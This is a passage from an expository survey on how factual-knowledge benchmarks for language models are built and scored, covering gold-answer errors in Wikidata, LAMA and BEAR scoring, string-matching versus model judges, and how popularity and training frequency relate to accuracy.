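Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) report a third audit in *DRBENCHER*. Their program generates questions that require both web searches and calculation, such as working out the air pressure on a mountain that the question describes but does not name. Two annotators judged each of 354 questions, and the first author made the final decision. They found 76 percent of the questions valid. Agreement between the annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of their disagreements were about ambiguity and errors by the language model that wrote the questions, and only about a tenth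 concerned outdated data.

Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 had outdated or incorrect data. Of these 30, 22 were about finance, where the figures came from company filings. Those 22 are not evidence of errors in Wikidata, although the full count is sometimes cited that way. In the other four subject areas, 8 of 250 questions (about 3 percent) had this fault, and some of their data may also have come from specialized databases rather than Wikidata.

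Ambiguous descriptions caused another 24 faults, and the language model introduced 19. In several biochemistry questions, for example, Wikidata correctly recorded that a compound was found in an organism, but the model's question falsely stated that the organism produced it.

These audits cover selected questions, so none of them gives an accuracy rate for Wikidata as a whole. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) examined the whole database, which then held about 1.15 billion statements. It looked for statements that editors had deleted or marked as deprecated, or that broke Wikidata's own rules. It found duplicate entries, missing statements and errors in how items were classified. Rule checks can catch a city entered as a college's founding date, but they miss plausible false values, such as a founding date that is off by two years.

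### How errors cap a score

Suppose a benchmark has false gold answers for a share e of its questions, and a model knows a share k of the facts. If it gives the true answer whenever it knows the fact, and never happens to give a false gold answer, its expected score is

s = k(1 − e).

Even a model that knows everything can't score above 1 − e. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 percent of the gold answers about famous subjects are false, compared with 20 percent of those about obscure ones. The table shows how models that know both groups equally well would score.

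| Facts known in each group | Score, famous | Score, obscure | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 80 | 18 points |
| 90% | 88 | 72 | 16 points |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 4 points |

All of these models appear to know less about obscure subjects, although none of them does. This false gap is larger for better models. The model that knows 90 percent of the facts has 28 percent of its answers about obscure subjects marked wrong, and nearly two-thirds of those answers were right.

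False gold answers explain much less of a weaker model's errors. GPT-3 scored 19 percent on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA. Even if a fifth of those gold answers were false, its real knowledge would be only about 24 percent by the formula, so false answers aren't the main reason for its low score. But they could account for most of the errors of a 2026 model that scores 75 percent on obscure facts.

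Errors could also favour some models over others. If the gold answer for Roku's headquarters is outdated and still says Los Gatos, a model whose training data ends in 2018 may match it, while a newer model that correctly answers San Jose is marked wrong.

Errors in the graph create a false gap between famous and obscure subjects only if they are more common among obscure ones. They probably are, because fewer people read and correct those entries, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of Wikidata questions starting from Wikipedia's list of its most important topics, and found 96 percent of a sample of 300 accurate. In Li's checks of obscure candidates, only 62 to 72 percent passed in the rounds that mixed many properties, but 29 of 30 passed when Li used only the most reliable properties. Part of the difference between the two studies therefore comes from which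 facts they asked about. Neither study compared famous and obscure subjects within the same relation, which would be a fairer test.

Selecting difficult questions raises the share of errors further. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have false gold answers, and several models together can answer 80 percent of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions that no model answered, plus the 50 faulty ones. A "hard" set of these 240 questions would have false gold answers for 21 percent of them, up from 5 percent in the full set.

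Something similar happened in Li's benchmark. The four or five questions whose answers were corrected (the count varies within the paper) had all been in the hardest level, for questions that none of the six reference models answered correctly. After the correction, they moved down two levels because some of the models had been right. Lee and colleagues also discarded questions that their own model could solve before showing the rest to annotators, which may have raised the share of faulty questions. They then tested models only on the 268 valid questions.

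Faulty answers can still have little effect on overall results. When Li removed 89 questions, nearly all because of shared names, the correlation between models' sizes and their scores barely changed. Faulty answers matter most when someone draws conclusions from a single very hard question or a small group of them.

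## Matching the model's answer to the stored one

Even when the gold answer is true, a benchmark can misjudge a model's answer because the two are worded differently. LAMA gives credit only if the model's top-ranked token is identical to the gold answer. The table shows five results that Petroni and colleagues published for BERT-large, with log probabilities converted to percentages (assuming natural logarithms).

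| Query | Gold answer | BERT-large's leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| English bulldog is a subclass of ___ | dog | dogs (74%), breeds (11%), dog (9%) |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party | Labor | Labour (27%), Conservative (20%), Green (9%), Liberal (6%), Labor (6%) |
| Pope Clement VII has the position of ___ | pope | cardinal (9%), Pope (8%), pope (7%) |
| The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___ | Philippines | Manila (4%), Philippines (3%) |
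| Sodium sulfide consists of ___ | sodium | water (30%), sulfur (18%), sodium (8%) |

"Dogs" is the plural of the right answer, but it scored 0. LAMA also gives a misspelled answer the same 0 as a wrong one. "Labour", which scored 0, looks like a spelling variant of "Labor", the name of Scholes's Australian party. But BERT's next answer was "Conservative", so it may have been listing British parties, in which case the 0 was deserved.

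For Clement VII, "Pope" and "pope" have a combined probability of about 16 percent, well above that of "cardinal", but "cardinal" ranks first because LAMA treats the two spellings as separate answers. "Manila" may be correct but more specific than the gold answer. BERT's first answer about sodium sulfide, "water", is wrong. However, "sulfur" would also have failed to match the gold answer, "sodium", even though the compound contains both elements.

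The paper lists 23 randomly picked examples from the T-REx part of LAMA, and BERT's first answer differs from the gold answer in 15. Up to four of those 15 answers are arguably right: "dogs", "Labour", "Manila" and "India". BERT gave "India" as a country with which Kenya has diplomatic relations, where the gold answer is Uganda. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but such mismatches are clearly not rare.

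### Answers that fit in one token

LAMA's single-token rule avoids comparing longer strings, but it limits which facts the benchmark can test. Petroni's team left out two of the five Google-RE relations because most of the objects in those relations were longer than one token.

The restriction gets worse as researchers add models, because each model has its own vocabulary. Wiland and colleagues counted how many of LAMA's facts a one-token rule would exclude for two later models. For RoBERTa-base, it would exclude an average of 63 percent across relations, and it would remove 90 percent of the capitals and every musical instrument. For XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model, the average is 32 percent. A fair comparison uses only tokens that all the models share, so adding one model can remove questions for all the others and change their scores.

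The rule also favours common answers, since the words that have their own token are mostly frequent ones. A high score on LAMA is therefore only weak evidence that a model knows answers with rare or long names.

### Shorter lists of candidates

Many later tests let the model choose only among answers of the right type, which prevents some of the mismatches above. "Dogs" cannot outrank "dog" if only "dog" is on the list, and "Manila" cannot appear on a list of countries.

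A short list of options also makes guessing easier. If a question about the composer Conti's birthplace offers Florence, Lima, Oslo and Tokyo, a model can pick Florence from his Italian name alone. Without the options, the name would only narrow the answer to towns in Italy.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, tested how much a model needs to know once it has a list of possible answers. They divided the task into typing (finding the right type of answer) and ranking (choosing among answers of that type). For each relation, they supplied a list of all the gold answers, 151 on average, which left only ranking.

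They compared BERT-base with fastText, an older method that gives each token a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. BERT, in contrast, computes new vectors for each sentence. For fastText, the researchers averaged the vectors of the subject's tokens to get a vector s, did the same for each candidate to get a vector c, and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity,

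cos(s, c) = (s · c) / (‖s‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The method uses no information about the relation except the list of candidates.

| Method | Vocabulary | P@1, LAMA | P@1, LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 tokens | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText | BERT's 30,000 tokens | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | 1 million tokens | 41.2 | 33.4 |

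With a large vocabulary, fastText slightly beat BERT. Answer skew doesn't explain this, because removing questions whose answer was the relation's most common one raised fastText's score to 42.5 and lowered BERT's to 35.7.

Conti was born in Florence and died in Vienna. fastText chooses the city closest to his name each time, so if both cities are on both lists, it cannot answer both questions correctly. It still scores 41 percent, which shows that many LAMA questions require only an association between two names when they come with a list.

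The result doesn't prove that BERT works this way, since two methods can reach similar scores by different means. The comparison also favours fastText, which needed a vocabulary 33 times the size of BERT's and cannot easily find the right type of answer by itself. No one appears to have published the same comparison for recent generative models.

### BEAR: comparing whole sentences

LAMA's blanks suit masked models such as BERT but not left-to-right models such as GPT. BEAR, the benchmark by Wiland's team, makes the two kinds comparable by scoring complete sentences:

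1. Insert each candidate into the template, as in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu".
2. For a left-to-right model, add up the log probabilities of all the tokens, each given the tokens before it.
3. For a masked model, hide one token at a time, along with any later tokens of the same word, and add up the log probabilities of the correct tokens.
4. Choose the sentence with the highest total.

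Candidates can have any number of tokens, and nobody has to interpret a written reply. However, the ranking can depend on whether the log probabilities are added or averaged. Suppose "gift" is one token with a log probability of −4, and "souvenir" is three tokens with −5, −1 and 0. "Gift" has the higher total (−4 against −6), but "souvenir" has the higher average (−2 against −4). The end of a long word is easy to predict from its beginning, so averaging favours long answers. Wiland and colleagues found that totals gave better results.

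BEAR achieves this comparability by narrowing the test. It keeps 60 of KAMEL's 234 relations. It drops "residence" because people move, "made from material" because Wikidata often lists only the main materials, and "country" because its subjects ranged from ships to websites. It also excludes many-to-many relations and entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023.

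The method is also slow for masked models, which need a separate pass for every token. With 23 candidates, about the average for BEAR, and sentences of ten tokens, one question takes 230 passes, compared with one pass in LAMA. The method needs token probabilities, which the providers of some commercial models don't offer.

A model that picks the right answer from BEAR's list may still fail to produce it without the list. If the subject's name rules out all but five of 23 candidates, a random guess among those five is right 20 percent of the time.

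### Comparing strings in written replies

When a model writes its own answer, the simplest check is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it equals the gold answer, usually after software standardises capitals and punctuation. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that most exact-match failures were correct answers written in a different form.

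One remedy is to accept aliases. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took them from Freebase. When the gold answer was "Sun Life Stadium", it also accepted "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium", other names for the same building. Another remedy, used by PopQA, is substring matching, which accepts any reply that contains the gold answer or an alias.

In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to the same replies. They asked 8,920 questions about laws and court cases, mostly from Wikidata, and let the models decline to answer. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that each method marked correct, for four small models given five solved examples.

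| Model | Exact match | With aliases | Substring, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 36 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 34 | 46 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 11 | 63 |

RecurrentGemma scores far higher than Mistral under exact match but well below it under substring match. Mistral's replies were wordy, so exact match mostly penalised its style.

Substring match accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a reply that a case "applies to the state of Louisiana, United States". The reply is false, but it contains the gold answer, "United States". By the same rule, "Nigeria" counts as correct when the gold answer is "Niger", and a reply that lists Florence, Rome and Naples counts as correct if the gold answer is any of the three. The rule also rejects "Messi" when the gold answer is "Lionel Messi",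 an example from *MINED* (2025), a test for models that also process images.

Aliases matter most when the stored answer and the model's answer are in different languages. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, took facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked about them in Arabic and English. In a pilot with 200 facts, adding aliases raised the number counted as known in English from 6 to 30. Without aliases, 24 of those 30 facts would have seemed unknown only because the names didn't match.

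For about 174,000 of the study's 791,000 facts, Aijaz's team took aliases from Wikipedia's redirects and links between languages. A model that was not part of the test supplied other aliases. To guard against false matches, the team never counted a hedged reply or a gold answer that already appears in the question as correct, and they required short numbers to match as complete numbers.

### How specific an answer must be

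Aliases don't help when the model's answer is more or less specific than the gold one. If the gold answer to "Where was Conti born?" is "Florence", the reply "Italy" is true but doesn't show that the model knows the city. If the gold answer is "Italy", substring match rejects the reply "Florence", even though it shows more knowledge than the question requires.

*Inside-Out* marks 12 of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions as unclear in this respect, including place of birth, headquarters and owner. The wording of the question can settle some cases. For example, PopQA asks in what city a person was born, which rules out "Italy". In other cases, the grader needs a rule for which answers to accept. For the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, the gold answer is "Volvo Buses", but *Inside-Out* also counts "Volvo" as correct.

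### Language models as judges

A language model can judge the reply if it receives the question and the gold answer. It can match "Messi" to Lionel Messi and detect that a sentence about Louisiana doesn't give the right jurisdiction.

*Inside-Out* compared such a judge with exact match on four Wikidata relations. Exact match found only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers. The study sampled 1,000 replies per question, so unusual wordings probably counted for more than they would in an ordinary test. Depending on the relation, 91 to 100 percent of the answers the judge accepted were correct.

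The researchers also estimated that the judge missed no correct answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. For spouses, they checked 135 of about 311,000 rejected answers and found no mistakes. That result is compatible with an error rate of about 2 percent, which would mean the judge had rejected more than 6,000 correct answers. The judge and exact match together had found only about 3,400.

Overall accuracy can hide such problems. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so exact match was more than 98 percent accurate while missing most of the correct answers.

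*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measures both kinds of error against human labels. Its questions came from search queries and trivia, not a knowledge graph, and its replies came from five systems, including GPT-4. The paper's own grader, FactForm, accepts a reply that matches the gold answer and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia. The table shows average credit because some graders give partial credit.

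| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Substring match | 6% | 28% |
| Model judge, correct or incorrect | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

Outdated or incomplete gold answers accounted for much of the credit the model judge withheld. FactForm can partly compensate for these flaws. Where the gold answers were adequate, the simpler judge did better than FactForm.

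Grading errors can also distort decisions about when a model should answer. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose how to adjust the models' stated confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the adjusted confidence scores blocked 57 more correct answers per 100 than the original scores did, but only 8 more wrong answers. On new questions, the overall harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

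Some judges also overrule the gold answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced gold answers with false ones and checked whether judges still graded against them. On PopQA questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.0 to 70.9 percent. GPT-5's fell only from 99.7 to 99.3 percent, so the problem is much smaller with at least one newer judge. Overruling a gold answer may correct an error in Wikidata, but it also makes the score depend partly on the judge's own knowledge.

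Newer judges also tend to agree. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2 percent of 4,160 replies. High agreement makes random errors unlikely, but both models could make the same mistake.

### Why grading errors matter more for obscure facts

Suppose a share k of a model's replies are correct, and a grader rejects a share r of the correct replies and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The measured score is then

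s = k(1 − r) + (1 − k)f.

The model judge in the table has r = 20 percent and f = 3 percent. If 90 percent of the replies about famous subjects are correct, the measured score is 72 percent, and nearly all the error comes from rejected correct answers. If only 5 percent of the replies about obscure subjects are correct, the score is 6.9 percent, and more than 40 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. Even a low rate of false acceptances can therefore account for much of a model's apparent knowledge of obscure subjects.

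Aijaz and colleagues compared their substring grader, which accepts aliases, with a model judge on 1,080 replies from each of four models. They weighted the results to reflect the full set of facts.

| Model | Total error | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 10.8% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
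| gpt-oss-120B | 13.4% | 10.7% | 2.8% |

These are percentages of all replies, so they can be large relative to the number of correct ones. By the study's own labels, Llama at least partly knew only about 7 percent of the facts in Arabic, so wrongly rejected answers making up 4.3 percent of all replies could hide a substantial part of its knowledge. The error rates also differ by up to 9 points between models, which makes small differences in their scores unreliable.

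This check used another language model's judgments as the standard, not a person's. When the researchers tried a second judge for Llama and Gemma, the estimated error changed by less than one point.

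## Popularity and frequency in training text

Models usually answer questions about famous subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. The common explanation is training frequency, meaning how often an entity, name or fact occurs in the text a model learned from. Training frequency is hard to measure because many companies do not publish their training text, and even when the text is public, working out which entity each name refers to takes a lot of computing. Most benchmark builders therefore use popularity, which is easier to measure, as a proxy.

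### What each proxy counts

PopQA measures popularity by page views, and EntityQuestions by the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks to the subject. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses sitelinks, which show how many language editions of Wikipedia cover an entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses the number of statements in the entity's Wikidata entry. Other researchers search text directly and count how often a name occurs, a subject occurs with a relation (as in the question set WiTQA), or a subject occurs with an object.

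| Proxy | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Page views | Readers' interest changes over time and may not match how much people write |
| Hyperlinks | Mentions without a link, and all text outside Wikipedia |
| Sitelinks | The amount of text, since a one-line article counts as much as a long one |
| Wikidata statements | The amount of text, since an automated import can add many statements about an obscure entity |
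| Occurrences of a name | Which bearer of the name the text is about |
| Subject with relation | Whether the text gives the right object |
| Subject with object | Whether the text states the relation between them |

Counting how often a name appears in training text measures the frequency of the string, not of the entity. For example, PopQA includes the question "In what country is Pierre?", which is about the capital of South Dakota. GPT-3 answered "France". A count of "Pierre" includes mentions of people with that first name, so it is high even if people rarely write about the city. Page views avoid this problem because they are counted separately for each article.

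PopQA uses name counts to select subjects but page views to measure popularity, which may introduce an artifact. A subject with few readers is more likely to be included if it shares its name with something common. For example, the question "What genre is Unknown?" is about a fantasy magazine that closed in 1943, and GPT-3 replied that "Unknown" is not a specific genre of music. PopQA's least-viewed subjects may therefore have ambiguous names unusually often, which would lower models' scores on them for a reason other than rarity. Repeating the analysis with only the subjects whose names are unique in Wikidata would test this.

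*When Not to Trust Language Models* did something similar with EntityQuestions, though for a different reason. EntityQuestions doesn't record which entity each question is about, so the paper matched the names to Wikidata. It could use only the 82 percent of questions whose subject matched a single item.

### Page views and accuracy in PopQA

For each of PopQA's relations, the researchers correlated the logarithm of the subject's page views with whether the model answered correctly (1 or 0). On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 100 to 1,000 views counts as much as one from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation was positive for almost every relation. It was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a much smaller model. Even a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only about 16 percent of the variation in correctness, so page views are a weak predictor of whether a model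 will answer an individual question correctly.

Some relations, such as country and sport, had high accuracy but a weak correlation between accuracy and the subject's popularity. On "country", none of the three models plotted did better on popular subjects. The researchers suggest that the models often guessed from clues in the name, which works as well for an obscure village as for a famous city. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the questions are easy to guess, so it doesn't show that a model knows rare and popular subjects equally well.

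The correlation between popularity and accuracy can even turn negative when subjects' names contain the answer. This happened for some models on the "capital" relation in EntityQuestions, where many of the least popular subjects have such names. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Accuracy was high for these subjects, lower for moderately popular ones, and high again for the most popular. A single correlation coefficient describes this U-shaped curve poorly, and its sign depends on which part of the popularity range the benchmark samples.

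Results on PopQA also suggested that larger models mostly gain knowledge of popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 20B scored 16 percent and GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Their overall scores of 25 and 35 percent imply scores of about 29 and 41 percent on the remaining questions. The gap was 3 points on the least popular questions and about 13 on the others. The researchers concluded that larger models need less exposure to learn a fact, but that no practical increase in size would let models learn much of the long tail. That forecast rests on models from 2022 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about models in 2026.

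### How a mix of relations can imitate a popularity effect

Comparing rare and popular subjects is misleading if the two groups are asked different kinds of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about rare entities and 100 about popular ones, and a model gets 10 percent of founding years and 70 percent of countries right, however popular the entity is. If more of the rare-entity questions ask for founding years, the model will score lower on rare entities even though popularity has no effect on its accuracy for either kind of question.

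| | Founding-year questions | Country questions | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare entities | 80 asked, 8 correct | 20 asked, 14 correct | 22% |
| Popular entities | 20 asked, 2 correct | 80 asked, 56 correct | 58% |

The model scores 36 points higher on popular entities only because the two groups have different mixes of founding-year and country questions. Popularity makes no difference within each relation. If both groups had equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the model would score 40 percent on each group.

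The mix of relations can also hide a real effect of popularity. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of founding years right for rare entities and 40 percent for popular ones, and gets 60 percent of countries right for rare entities and 90 percent for popular ones. Popularity adds 30 points within each relation. But if 80 percent of the questions about rare entities are about countries, and 80 percent of those about popular entities are about founding years, the model scores 50 percent on both groups.

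The remedy is to compare rare and popular entities within each relation, then average the differences using the same weights for both groups. PopQA's positive correlations within relations show that its popularity effect is not just a result of the mix of relations. But the score of 19 percent on the 4,000 least popular questions combines all 16 relations, whose shares may differ from those in the rest of the benchmark, so that score alone can't show how much of the gap is due to popularity.

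For one of its analyses, *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses relative popularity, which largely avoids this problem. For a subject with v page views in relation r, it is

z = (log v − mᵣ) / sᵣ,

where mᵣ and sᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of log page views in that relation. A film with z = 1 is popular for a film, and a city with z = 1 is popular for a city. Grouping questions by z gives each group a similar mix of relations, provided that popularity is distributed in a similar way within each.

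Comparing popular and rare entities within each relation doesn't remove every confound. Rare entities may have more ambiguous names and more wrong gold answers, and their answers may be easier or harder to guess.

### Counting subjects and objects together

A model can learn where someone was born only from text that connects the person to the place, so counting joint mentions seems more direct than counting page views. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) counts the training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more of these documents. The test sets included Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. PopQA's creators point out that it is often hard to tell which relation such a query is about, so it is also hard to rule out that the mix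 of questions affected the result.

Two studies from 2025 repeated such counts with OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. They found high correlations, 0.93 and 0.82, but the two figures measure different things.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact and language, they counted the training documents that contain the names of both the subject and the object. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Since a single answer is either right or wrong, these probabilities must be averages over groups of facts.

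Averaging recall within groups of facts can make its correlation with document count look much stronger. Suppose there are four groups of 100 facts, with each fact appearing in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents depending on its group, and a model recalls 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of them respectively. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of document count is 1 across the four groups but about 0.26 across the 400 individual facts, because every group contains both recalled and forgotten facts.

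Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers by choosing, for each language, the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The English threshold was 82 percent accurate, which they treat as strong evidence that frequency predicts recall. But OLMo recalled most of the English facts, so always predicting "recalled" would be nearly as accurate. The table makes this comparison for four languages, using the published counts that exclude facts whose names are identical in several languages.

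| Language | Facts | Predicted correctly from frequency | Correct if the prediction is always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 751 | 747 ("recalled") |
| Spanish | 933 | 546 | 497 ("recalled") |
| Russian | 1,084 | 761 | 748 ("not recalled") |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 988 | 987 ("not recalled") |

Spanish has the largest improvement of the 12 languages, about 5 percentage points. Frequency is still related to recall in these data. In English, OLMo recalled 83 percent of the facts above the threshold and 39 percent of those below it, although only 18 facts were below. But frequency is a poor guide to which individual facts the model knows.

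OLMo also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question. The researchers attribute most of these successes to transfer from English. They found that the model's internal representations of questions about rare facts were closer to those of the English versions when it answered correctly than when it did not. But the successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, so some may have been lucky guesses.

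In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied whole relations instead of single facts. For some relations, multiplying a model's internal representation of almost any subject by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector can produce the representation of the right object. The researchers tested this by editing representations, for example to make a model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and scored each relation by the share of edits that succeeded. The correlation between this score and how often the relation's subjects and objects occur together on average was 0.82.

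It is therefore not a correlation between frequency and correct answers. The paper also gives a figure of 0.74 involving accuracy, but doesn't make clear whether accuracy was correlated with frequency or with the editing score. Editing success and accuracy can differ, as they did for stars and their constellations. These occurred together only about 21 times on average, and 44 percent of edits succeeded, yet OLMo named the right constellation 84 percent of the time after seeing five examples. OLMo may have guessed some of these answers from the star's name, since a name like Alpha Centauri points to Centaurus.

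Merullo and colleagues left out one relation, between landmarks and continents, because 74 percent of its answers were "Antarctica". They also compared counts of how often two names appear together in whole documents with counts from the limited-length sequences that OLMo reads. The document counts were slightly too high, because two names far apart in a long document may never appear in the same sequence. But the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99, so the choice makes little difference.

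A bigger uncertainty is whether joint mentions state the fact. Both studies cite T-REx as evidence that joint mentions usually do. But T-REx's accuracy figures come from Wikipedia abstracts, and a long web page can mention Paris and France many times without saying that Paris is the capital.

### Popular subjects and popular answers

Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large scored higher on LAMA when the object of a fact occurred more often in the model's training text, but not when the subject did. If BERT were recalling facts about subjects, one would expect frequent subjects to help too.

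Skewed answer distributions and names that give away the answer probably explain most of LAMA's result. BERT favours common answers, so it is often right when the gold answer is common. Even obscure subjects, such as small islands off Antarctica, can have answers that are easy to guess. Subject counts are also unreliable when several entities share a name. LAMA's result is therefore not good evidence that a subject's frequency has no effect on what a model learns.

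Ni and colleagues separated these influences in later models. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Qwen with up to 32 billion parameters, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They used the number of sitelinks to measure the popularity of the entity in the question and of the correct answer, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both.

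These three counts tend to rise together, so the researchers computed partial correlations. They ranked the questions by each count and by correctness, removed the part of each ranking that the other two counts could predict, and correlated what was left. The table gives the lowest and highest partial correlation with correctness among the models. The basketball row covers only three models because the others got too few answers right.

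| Questions | Popularity of question entity | Popularity of correct answer | Articles mentioning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 0.094 to 0.319 | −0.041 to −0.005 | 0.083 to 0.347 |
| Song performers | 0.010 to 0.231 | −0.028 to 0.186 | 0.213 to 0.391 |
| Players' birthplaces | 0.000 to 0.219 | 0.175 to 0.321 | 0.073 to 0.245 |

The paper concludes that joint mentions are the strongest predictor of accuracy, which holds in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but often by a small margin. For film directors, the answer's own popularity made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for the other counts. For birthplaces, the place's popularity mattered more than the player's in two of the three models, much as in LAMA. Guessing is a likely reason, since a model that names a large city will sometimes be right. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors also suggest guessing, since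 only 13 percent of its wrong birthplaces were distinct answers, compared with about 80 percent for films and songs.

Another result in the paper is harder to interpret. Among facts with similar numbers of joint mentions, models did better when the ratio of joint mentions to the question entity's sitelinks was high. If the numbers of joint mentions were equal, a high ratio would mean a less popular question entity, but the table shows that models do better on popular question entities when joint mentions are held constant. The groups were probably broad enough that facts with a high ratio also had more joint mentions, in which case the ratio adds little information.

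Ni and colleagues concluded that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, or more closely associated with the entity in the question. For the five models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the wrong answer was more popular in 48 to 64 percent of errors about films, 44 to 60 percent about songs and 69 to 79 percent about birthplaces.

Even if a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the correct ones, the wrong answer would be more popular than the correct one about half the time. The share would be somewhat higher in practice, because models make more errors when the correct answer is obscure. The figures for films and songs are therefore weak evidence of a preference for popular answers, while those for birthplaces are much stronger. GPT-3.5 Turbo even showed the opposite pattern on films, where its typical wrong director had 5 sitelinks and the typical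 correct one had 21.

Among wrong answers about films and songs, a model was more confident when its answer often appeared in the same articles as the entity in the question (partial correlations of 0.14 to 0.66). For birthplaces, the correlations were close to zero or slightly negative. Confidence can therefore reflect how often two names appear together rather than knowledge of how they are related. A model might confidently name a film's producer as its director.

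### Popularity in open-ended answers

Each question in PopQA and similar benchmarks covers one fact. BeQu, the benchmark from *Beyond Questions*, instead prompts a model for all its knowledge about an entity and compares the reply with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model mentions.

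Giordano and Razniewski divided BeQu's entities into three levels by their number of Wikidata statements and tested 200 from each.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
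| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

Recall rose clearly with popularity for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, mostly between the middle and top levels. Llama 4 Scout's recall was low at every level, and the small differences between levels could largely be due to chance.

The prompt may have caused part of the rise. It suggests listing 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects, but perhaps only 5 or 10 about less popular ones. A model that follows this advice will list fewer facts about obscure entities even if it could list more. In a separate experiment, changing the suggested numbers moved GPT-5.4's recall between about 21 and 27 percent. The comparison would be fairer if the prompt suggested the same number of facts for every entity.

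The entities in the lowest level also aren't very obscure, because BeQu only includes entities with at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The facts differ between levels, as the questions do in the founding-year example. Web pages about a celebrity and about a small railway station contain different kinds of information, so equal recall would not mean equal knowledge of the same relations.

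### Estimating what causes an answer

Correlations can't show whether a model gives an answer because two names often occur together. The most direct test would be to train a second model on altered text, which is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect without retraining. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, using LAMA's facts and the paraphrased templates from ParaRel. They tested three hypotheses about why a model predicts a particular object:

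- **Exact match:** the model has seen the complete sentence, such as "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta", and repeats its object.
- **Pattern with object:** the object is the one that occurs most often with the template's wording, whatever the subject.
- **Subject with object:** the object is the one that occurs most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the relation.

Testing the subject-with-object hypothesis requires prompts for which the object that most often appears with the subject is the wrong answer. In the training text, "Paris" occurs in the same sentence as "France" 31,535 times and "Germany" 3,042 times, so a model that relies on these counts will answer "France" even to "Paris is not the capital of ___". The researchers wrote 194 such "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer as the original prompts but express a different relation.

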